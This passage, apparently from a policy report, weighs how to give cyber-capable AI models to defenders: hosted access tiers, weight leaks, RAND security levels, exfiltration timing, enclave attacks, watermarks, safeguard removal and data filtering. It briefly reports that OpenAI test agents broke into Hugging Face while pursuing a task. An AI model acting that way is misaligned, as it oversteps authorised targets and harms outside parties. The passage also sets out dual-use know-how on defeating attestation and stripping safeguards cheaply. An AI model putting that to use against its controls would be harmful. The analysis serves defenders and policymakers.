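The program has continued to spread since October. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which sends engineers as well as models to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. It conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Interact Software, which makes office intranets, announced in *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that it had Mythos 5.1 under Defense Access by the end of the month. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude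 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work if they passed the Cyber Verification Program and met further conditions.

### OpenAI's tiers and the versions of Astra

OpenAI vets defenders through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as a framework based on identity and trust. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan. OpenAI weighs these against the risk and does not approve everyone. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on OpenAI's stronger account protection, while organisations may instead declare that their own single sign-on resists phishing.

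Daybreak is OpenAI's wider program for giving defenders cyber models and tools. OpenAI divided it into two tiers on 10 August 2026 (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*). Daybreak Blue, the recommended starting point, offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI measured how often each combination of model and access level responded to requests for advanced work, such as developing a chain of exploits.

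| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary, with filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol's training still led it to refuse them. OpenAI had to supply a differently trained model to raise the figure from 2 to 95 per cent. A provider can therefore widen access in two stages, by removing the filters for users it trusts to some extent and reserving the model that refuses less for users it trusts more.

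A more permissive model can perform worse on some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on an OpenAI test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A utility that needs clear repair instructions could find the less permissive model more useful.

OpenAI staged its next model, GPT-6 Astra, more cautiously. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level on OpenAI's scale of cyber capability. The public version does defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also flag legitimate work.

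OpenAI at first gave only a small group of "alpha testers" access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. It told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access program, but would not name the organisations. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra could help defenders with less risk of misuse. Outsiders would find this condition harder to check than a date or a published test score.

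In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, and offered it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the new model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. OpenAI verifies customers' identities more strictly, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

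OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services and could not otherwise take part. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists public bodies abroad that have had access: NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry that uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Most of these are specialist agencies with a good deal of safety capacity.

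### A small group or a wide one

Limiting access to a small group makes most sense when a model is new. The provider can vet each member closely, and the makers of widely used software can fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic admitted in June that nobody had good enough safeguards for general release, which supports this approach, at least for the first months.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought Glasswing's expansion was a good move but doubted how much it would help organisations with fewer resources. In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, she also asked whether AI companies should be the ones to run such partnerships, set the terms and invite participants. Government review of Specialized Access addresses part of her concern, but Anthropic still designs the tiers. In April, Anthropic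 suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large projects of this kind.

Opening tiered access to anyone who applies reduces the problem of needing an invitation, but users complain about what the lower tiers leave out. Many defenders were running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some security researchers argue that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own figure of 2 per cent for Daybreak Blue supports their argument when the work involves advanced offensive techniques. The limits matter less to a utility that wants to find and patch its own flaws, which Daybreak Blue allows.

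Other critics worry that companies are loosening restrictions too readily. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability and three days later released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI made both decisions under the same safety framework, which covers how capable a model is but not who gets to use it. The decisions were consistent because OpenAI had found GPT-5.6-Cyber to be below the Critical threshold, but who could be trusted with it was left to a separate vetting process.

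The results so far do not settle the dispute. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, a total drawn from 33 survey reports by organisations that sorted their findings in different ways. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Anthropic has not published how many of the flaws the partners have fixed.

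Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that in early November Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 217 fixes in Anthropic's public register, out of 5,276 entries validated as real and distinct. This is a poor result for the outside maintainers who receive such reports, many of whom lack the staff to deal with them all. It is weaker evidence about the partners' own systems, because Anthropic's dashboard showed a total of 37,966 findings and so can't include all of the partners' 129,000.

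The quality of the reports also varies. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. By contrast, when ENISA and its partner CERT-EU reviewed 27 projects, maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 potential issues they assessed. Both samples are small, and the results may differ partly because specialists did more checking in one case than in the other before contacting maintainers. If so, giving a model to thousands more teams would help most where the teams can check its findings themselves.

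### What can fail while the weights stay put

Hosting protects the weights from a careless recipient, but unapproved people can still gain access to the model. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. They had used it regularly for two weeks, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

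The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) adds that the group located the model with the help of information leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

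If Bloomberg's account is right, the leak bypassed the vetting of Glasswing partners because it came through a firm working for the provider. A provider's contractors therefore need controls at least as strict as those it requires of recipients. The case also shows the limits of revocation, since a provider can close an account in minutes only if it knows that someone unauthorised is using it.

Anthropic's October rules address several of these weaknesses among recipients. Replacing keys every week limits how long a stolen one works. Caps on users make it harder to share access widely, and approval does not carry over between parts of a company that have separate accounts. An organisation cannot pass its access on to an outside testing firm, which has to apply in its own name. OpenAI has required all individual Daybreak users to log in with hardware security keys since 1 September. A hardware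 key would make a shared password useless on its own, but it would not stop an approved employee from letting a friend use the model.

A model can also cause harm when every user is authorised. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in its own test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, while pursuing an assigned task. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained the later model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and based a safety test for it on the incident.

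When it set out its plans for Astra, OpenAI said it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but members of Daybreak get access so that they can work with fewer of those safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards carries extra risk from its own behaviour as well as from misuse. It advises customers to run such models in an environment isolated from the open internet and sensitive live systems, and to test its boundaries regularly.

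A large security firm can probably follow this advice. The water utility may have no spare equipment to test on and nobody who knows how to isolate it. An agent that moved from a test machine into the live controls could then stop the pumps without any attacker. For such a recipient, a scanner that only reports findings is safer than an agent that can act, even if both use the same model on the same provider's servers.

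### Taking access back

A provider that hosts a model can reduce access as well as widen it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 approved users, all its workspaces automatically lose their special access until it is back within the limit. A defender that fails to qualify for a higher tier keeps any lower tier it already has.

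OpenAI made a larger reversal in August, when it delayed Astra's planned release for everyone after safety tests showed that the model had critical hacking abilities. The rollout began about a month later, in steps that frustrated some users. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon. Governments can also force a reversal, as the United States did in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.

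Pausing a release before it starts mainly delays defenders' work, but withdrawing a model they already use can interrupt repairs, leaving them with known flaws and without the tool that was helping them write and test patches. A provider can reduce this harm by cutting off the riskiest functions first and keeping code review and patching available, which is easier when access is already divided into tiers.

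## How transferred weights are copied, and what protects them

A provider that hosts its model can switch off the riskiest functions or close an account. It can do neither after handing over readable weights, and anyone who can read the file can copy it. Before the transfer, the provider can make copying harder or mark each copy so that it can trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

### Two models that escaped

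Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023. CyberScoop reports that Meta gave the full model, including the weights, only to selected researchers, and said it would approve them case by case. The following month, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread through BitTorrent, and one person proposed adding the link to Meta's code repository.

Meta sent copyright takedown requests, but these could not remove copies people had already downloaded. That June, members of the U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law wrote to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023) to ask how it had assessed the risk of the release and how it was changing its practices in view of the model's "unrestrained availability".

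The second case began in January 2024, when an unknown model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, said in a statement in VentureBeat that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. Mistral had made it quickly to start working with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning each weight had been rounded to take up less space, and it carried a watermark.

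Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, but The Decoder reports that it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly released model, in most early user tests. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better. These informal tests are weak evidence, but they suggest that sending an older, compressed version of a model isn't enough to make a transfer harmless. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the case does not show how a tightly controlled transfer would fare.

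In the best-known leak of 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, but they used it on servers where Anthropic still controlled the weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was nearly inevitable. Anthropic had given access to only a small group of organisations, but he estimated that thousands of people inside them could probably use the model. His argument applies more strongly to weights, because an employee who can read the file can leak the model permanently.

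In its study of how to secure model weights, RAND (2024) counted one known leak of a leading model and arguably a second, citing the LLaMA and Mistral cases. It warned that the public learns of only some attacks, and that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. The small number of publicised thefts is therefore poor evidence that recipients have kept their copies safe.

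### The odds with many recipients

Suppose that each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year, and that the recipients' losses are independent of one another. The chance that all *n* of them keep the weights safe is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

Chance of at least one loss = 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>

One loss is enough to put the model beyond the provider's control. The chance of at least one loss in a year is about 10 per cent with 10 recipients, 39 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200. Holding the weights for longer has the same effect as adding recipients, so with 50 recipients the chance rises to 78 per cent over three years.

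An average can hide the fact that a few recipients account for most of the risk. If 40 of the 50 recipients each have a 0.2 per cent annual chance of losing the weights and the other ten each have a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one recipient loses them is 45 per cent a year. If the provider gives those ten hosted access instead, that chance falls to 8 per cent. A provider therefore reduces the risk much more by changing the form of transfer for its weakest recipients than by making its strongest ones slightly safer.

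The assumption that recipients' risks are independent is doubtful, because recipients often run the same software and hire the same contractors. RAND mentions the WannaCry ransomware attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. If half of each recipient's 1 per cent risk came from a flaw common to all 50, the chance of at least one loss would fall from 39 per cent to 23 per cent. But in one year out of 200, the shared flaw would expose every copy at once.

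Other links between recipients raise the risk. A longer list of recipients is harder to keep secret and gives an attacker more chances to find a weak one. An attacker who has failed at one site may use what they learned there at the next. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and no public record of transfers is large enough to replace it with a measured rate. The formula is most useful for showing how quickly a risk that looks small for one recipient grows with the number of copies.

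### What RAND's security levels demand

RAND's study draws on interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, known as attack vectors, in nine categories. These attack vectors include exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, bribery, an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND found real examples of the vast majority of them.

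Strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Good software security, for instance, would not stop a bribed employee. One of the 38 attack vectors is an additional, less secure copy of the data, which a provider creates when it sends weights to a poorly protected recipient.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at level 3 must also meet every requirement of levels 1 and 2.

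| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of its demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who opens them, and a second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, an outside test of the defences, and qualified staff on call at all hours |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard or in an isolated room, dedicated machines, and background checks |
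| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Weights on physically separate equipment, hardware limits on outgoing data, and protected processors |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, and eight independent layers of defence |

The small-town water utility could perhaps manage level 1, where the security team can be one person. It could meet part of level 2 by paying outside providers, because RAND accepts an outside team for emergencies and considers a standard cloud company's data centre secure enough at that level. Level 3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger, and that could easily exceed the utility's entire staff.

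This gap is serious because level 3 is the lowest level designed to stop insiders, and an insider leaked Mistral's model. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2. A small recipient could therefore meet every requirement it is capable of meeting and still be exposed to a leak by an insider.

RAND wrote its security levels for AI developers, but they also cover models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. At level 4, no third party may have access to the weights. Read strictly, this rule excludes most recipients. A provider could comply only by treating the recipient's machine room as one of the provider's own secure sites and setting the rules for who may enter.

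The upper levels are also less settled than they appear in the table. The specialists largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a provider could use proven technology to build a level 5 facility for running trained models. The design relies on strict separation between parts of the system and on one-way data links. Users would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A hospital that wanted to adapt its model every few months probably could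 not accept those limits.

A recipient can also learn things that are not in the file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level scheme to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, and identifies 44 attack vectors. People can pass on some of this knowledge in a short conversation. A provider that sends engineers to help a recipient install a model should therefore decide beforehand what the engineers may explain.

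### How long it takes to copy a model

Their size gives large models some natural protection. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Copying it out over a 1-gigabit-a-second connection takes about 2.3 hours. It takes 9.7 days at 10 megabits a second and 2.7 years at 100 kilobits a second.

A limit on outgoing data can turn an overnight theft of the weights into one that takes years. RAND suggests that at level 3, some kinds of direct access to the weights should together output less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year. At level 4, hardware would limit the total output across all connections to perhaps 5 per cent a year.

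Such limits still allow a lot of text, because text is tiny compared with a model. At six bytes a word, 1 per cent of 1.05 terabytes, spread over a year, would let the model write almost five million words a day. A utility that wants reports on its software would be unlikely to reach the limit, but a service that produced images, speech or video might soon do so. Some of RAND's specialists considered this measure extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

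Compression weakens the protection. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that a thief willing to do extra work later to restore the model could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100, compared with storing them at two bytes each. For a model already stored at one byte per weight, the factor would be half that, or 8 to 50.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file | File 8 times smaller | File 50 times smaller |
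|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.7 days | 29 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.7 years | 4 months | 19 days |
| 1 per cent of the file's size a year | 100 years | 12.5 years | 2 years |

The evidence for the smaller factor is better. In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16 times, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 1.6 per cent. The evidence for the larger factors consists partly of signs that bigger models compress more easily, including a measurement of how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals. A close match in the weights does not prove that the model would still work as well. Even so, a careful provider would base its limit on the size of the smallest useful copy, not the size of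 the original file. RAND similarly suggested in 2024 assuming that the effective size of the weights was at least ten times smaller than their actual size.

Slowing a copy helps the defender only if somebody might notice the theft. Brown and colleagues model detection as a fixed daily chance *p*, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>. Suppose the recipient has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day and limits outgoing data to 100 kilobits a second. A thief copying the full file would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts. If the file were 8 times smaller, the chance of success would be 29 per cent, and if it were 50 times smaller, 82 per cent.

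Suppose that nobody at the utility regularly reads the logs, and the daily chance of detection is only 0.1 per cent. Even the full file, which takes 2.7 years to copy, would then have a 38 per cent chance of getting out undetected. A provider that imposes a data limit on a recipient with few staff should therefore also watch the connection or arrange for another organisation to do so, such as a security company that already works for the utility.

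Data limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Brown and colleagues exclude this case from their model by assuming that the thief has no physical access. If a recipient's staff can plug a drive into the machine and read the weights, they can copy them however slow the internet connection is.

### A sealed deployment, step by step

Sealed deployment tries to solve this problem by letting the recipient use the weights without being able to read them. Most designs depend on a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave. This is a protected part of a processor and its memory that even the machine's owner should be unable to look into. The wider technique is known as confidential computing. If a developer sent the water utility its flaw-finding model in this form, the process would go roughly as follows:

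1. *Encryption.* The developer encrypts the weights and sends the utility the scrambled file. Without the key, the file is useless, so it can travel on an ordinary disk.
2. *Attestation.* When the utility starts the machine, the processor computes a short code from the software in the enclave. Any change to the software would change the code. The processor signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, and sends the result to the developer.
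3. *Key release.* The developer's server checks the signature and compares the code with that of the approved software. If both are correct, it sends the key in a form that only this enclave can open.
4. *Running.* The software decrypts the weights inside the enclave and answers the utility's requests. It lets out only the answers.
5. *Key withdrawal.* The key expires after a set time, and the machine must attest again to get a new one. To end the utility's use, the developer refuses to renew it.

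RAND sets stricter conditions for confidential computing at level 4. The key that protects the weights should originate inside the enclave and never leave it. The enclave should run only signed, audited programs that cannot output the weights or the key. The hardware must also resist physical attack. RAND said that in 2024 the versions for graphics processors, on which large models mainly run, did not meet this condition.

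The fifth step requires choosing how long a key lasts. If it lasts 30 days and the developer discovers misuse at a random moment, the utility can keep using the model for another 15 days on average. A one-day key cuts the delay to half a day, but the utility loses the model within a day if its connection fails. A utility that has followed official advice to take its control systems off the internet may have no connection at all. Somebody would then have to carry each renewal to the machine by hand, which makes very short keys impractical.

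Companies already sell the main components. Nvidia began shipping a version of its H100 processor for confidential computing in 2023, according to a history of the technology on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. In 2024, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI in their clouds. In May 2025, Google announced protected clusters of H100s on which customers could train and run models.

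These cloud services face an easier problem than the utility's developer does, because the machines stand in the cloud company's guarded building and the customer never touches them. In a sealed deployment on the recipient's premises, the seal is supposed to keep out the same organisation that has the machine.

### When the holder can open the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. SC Media reports that they used widely available electronics to extract secret keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors, and Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and an organisation that runs a server in its own building normally has both.

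The researchers could also defeat the attestation of Nvidia's protected graphics processors, because these rely on the Intel or AMD environment as the basis for trust, as SecurityWeek explains. An attacker could then run AI workloads with none of the protection that the attestation promises, according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

For a sealed deployment, this undermines the second step. An unprotected machine could send the developer's server a valid-looking proof and receive the key. The recipient could then copy the weights, and refusing to renew the key later would not disable the copy.

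Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research it addresses extends earlier attacks to three newer generations of its server processors. Two of those earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had become public weeks before and worked on machines with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix.

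*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are meant to address. The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud company, which can post guards and search visitors. It is much less useful to a developer whose model is in someone else's machine room, so Schneier's objection is stronger here.

Some attacks did not require opening the machine. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that broke one of AMD's protections, and HyperTheft, a 2024 study that recovered model weights despite the protection around them. In February 2025, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws, but a fix protects only the recipients that install it, and a recipient with little safety capacity may take months to do so.

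A seal still helps if the recipient is honest but careless. It would stop an employee from copying the file to a laptop and posting it, as happened at one of Mistral's customers, and would make the weights much harder to read for a thief who broke in over the network. The developer should assume that the seal will eventually fail if the recipient wants the weights and has a competent laboratory, or if the recipient's government might seize the machine.

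The earlier comparison of forms of transfer assumed a 3 per cent chance that the weights would be lost from a sealed machine, and that revocation could still prevent 30 per cent of the harm. Those figures are suitable for a cooperative utility. If a recipient were as likely to lose the weights from a sealed machine as from an ordinary one (10 per cent), and revocation prevented none of the harm, the net value at a harm of 1,000 would drop from 69 to −10. That is lower than the value of handing over readable weights, because the seal would inconvenience the recipient without reducing the risk.

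A developer can compensate for the chips' weakness with physical protection. At level 4, RAND requires guards and digital systems on every route to the equipment, so that neither one person nor two together can reach it without further approval, and it bans phones and other digital devices nearby. A defence ministry could probably arrange this. A village waterworks would do better to keep the machine in a guarded data centre and connect to it remotely, though it would lose some of the privacy that made running the model locally attractive.

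### Tracing a copy and enforcing a contract

If the weights leak anyway, the provider can identify which recipient's copy it was by checking for a watermark, a hidden pattern put into the weights without noticeably changing how the model behaves. This requires giving each recipient a different pattern. Brown and colleagues compared watermarks with two other defences, making weights harder to compress and making them harder for an intruder to find. They judged watermarks the most promising because they were cheap and reasonably robust, though most of the experiments used small models.

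The model that leaked from Mistral's customer had a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace the leak. Mensch publicly attributed the leak to an employee of the customer. But the watermark did not stop the employee from posting the file or give Mistral a way to get the copies back.

Watermarks have other limits. They identify the organisation that received the copy, not the person who leaked it, so a company where hundreds of employees can read the weights still has to find the culprit from its own records. The recipient may also be a victim, if an intruder stole the copy from a well-run machine room. And the provider has to obtain the leaked weights before it can look for the watermark. This is easy if a criminal posts them online, but the provider may never get a copy if an intelligence agency runs the stolen model on its own servers.

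A fingerprint uses characteristics that the model already has, such as its unusual answers to a set of test questions, rather than an added hidden pattern. The provider records these characteristics and checks whether a suspicious model shares them, which can help when only that model's answers are available. A match can show that the suspicious model probably descends from the provider's own, but not which recipient lost the copy if all of them received identical weights. Later training may also change some of the characteristics and make the match less certain.

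A cryptographic signature lets a recipient check whether a file is still the one the provider sent. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes advice from Microsoft and Nvidia to check a model's signature before testing how it behaves. Tests alone could miss a harmful change hidden in the weights. Checking the signature protects a utility against a tampered delivery, but it does not limit copying, because a perfect copy also passes. The two companies accept that a developer "cannot control every copy or subsequent modification".

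The provider's contract can require the recipient to report a breach within a day, allow inspections and delete the weights when the agreement ends. Even after a deletion, nobody can prove that no other copy exists. The threat of damages may deter a large bank from breaking the contract, but a small utility could never pay for the harm from a serious attack carried out with a model it had lost. A provider may also be unable to enforce a judgment against a foreign state.

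Contracts and licences also do little to restrain strangers who download a leaked copy. *Runaway LLaMA* points out the irony that Meta's licence restrained the people least likely to cause harm. Stanford researchers held back the weights of Alpaca, their version of LLaMA, while they discussed the matter with Meta, but people with bad intentions could use the leaked model.

Tracing is most useful for deciding what to transfer next. A provider that knows which recipient lost a copy can offer that recipient only hosted access in future, or require better security before sending a newer model. The prospect of losing access to later models may persuade a recipient to guard its current one, particularly if the recipient depends on regular updates. It would have less effect on a recipient that already has everything it wants.

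## What a copied model can be used for

A provider may find out whose copy of the weights leaked, but it cannot monitor, patch or switch off the leaked copy. That copy runs on somebody else's machines and sends the provider no data, and a thief has no reason to install an update.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a developer cannot roll back an open release. The developer can slow the model's spread by halting downloads and give people less reason to use it by publishing a safer replacement. Both steps work better on casual users than on a thief who wanted that particular model.

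Most people who get a leaked model could not alter it themselves, but they may be able to use a version that someone else has altered. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts holders into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. One professional team can strip the safeguards and republish the model, and ordinary users can then download it.

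Altered versions also make the provider's tests less informative. A provider tests one model before handing it over, but holders may then retrain it, compress it, merge it with another model or connect it to tools, and others may alter those versions again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that the gap between the tested model and the models in use grows with each generation. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 labelled descendants of four small open-weight models on Hugging Face. Those it selected for closer study included coding assistants, cybersecurity tools and models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals.

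Testing how often the original model refuses harmful requests therefore shows little about a copy. Testing what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights shows more, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider such audits one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* calls for developers to test how well safeguards resist removal before an open release. It says that hundreds of public benchmarks measure what models can do, but almost none systematically measure safety.

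### The cost of removing safeguards

In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta chat model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing. Undoing the safety training of newer models has not proved much harder. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that in April 2026 Yong and colleagues spent $500 to do this to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 100 to 5 per cent. OpenAI's researchers did much the same to their own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025.

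| Model | Year | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 2023 | Under $200 | Safety training undone |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | No separate figure | Refusals near 0%, with general abilities intact |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | $500 | Refusals down from 100% to 5% |

These figures exclude the researchers' skill and time, and refusal rates don't measure the quality of a model's answers. But the sums are tiny compared with the $200,000 or more that the processors for a model like Llama 3.1 405B cost, so anyone who can afford to run a stolen model of that size can probably afford to remove its safeguards.

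Removing safeguards is cheap because safety training mostly suppresses a model's knowledge without erasing it. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, argues that suppression is a plausible safeguard only where people can reach the model solely through interfaces that the developer monitors. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a safeguarded model and one stripped of its safeguards widens as models get larger. A thief may therefore get more from the same few hundred dollars with each new generation of models.

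### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give a thief knowledge the model never learned. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from unfiltered text, while the others learned from text with documents that might teach them about biological threats removed.

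The filter first searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept the roughly 92 per cent that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model could then check the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this check and removed every document the search had flagged. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

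The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice exam on related but harmless biology, to avoid working with dangerous material. Always picking the longest answer was enough to score 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than the unfiltered one, but did about as well on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

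O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, but the whole attempt took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who got that far could easily continue.

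For someone retraining a copied model for harmful use, a shortage of good training material will probably be a bigger obstacle than computing power. One exam and its accompanying biology texts cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That might stop a small criminal group, but it would be less of an obstacle for a state laboratory that already has the experts and the data.

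A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summaries. Adding circuit breaking, a later form of training that disrupts how a model processes harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences they tested worked when they both retrained a model and supplied the information.

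O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can look up the answer doesn't need the model much. This argument is convincing when the answer is a single fact in a single paper, but less so if the model can combine twenty papers and explain the result to a beginner.

The same weakness could be useful in a staged transfer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database open only to trusted users. A provider that hands over filtered weights could do something similar. It could close the database if the recipient became careless, but could not take back what the recipient had already looked up.

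Filtering suits some recipients much better than others. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient letters loses little if filtering removes information about making viruses more infectious. The water utility relies on its model's information about how intruders exploit controllers, so filtering that out would make a copied model safe but leave the utility with little use for it. Filtering also seems to work on precise knowledge but not on general behaviour. For example, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

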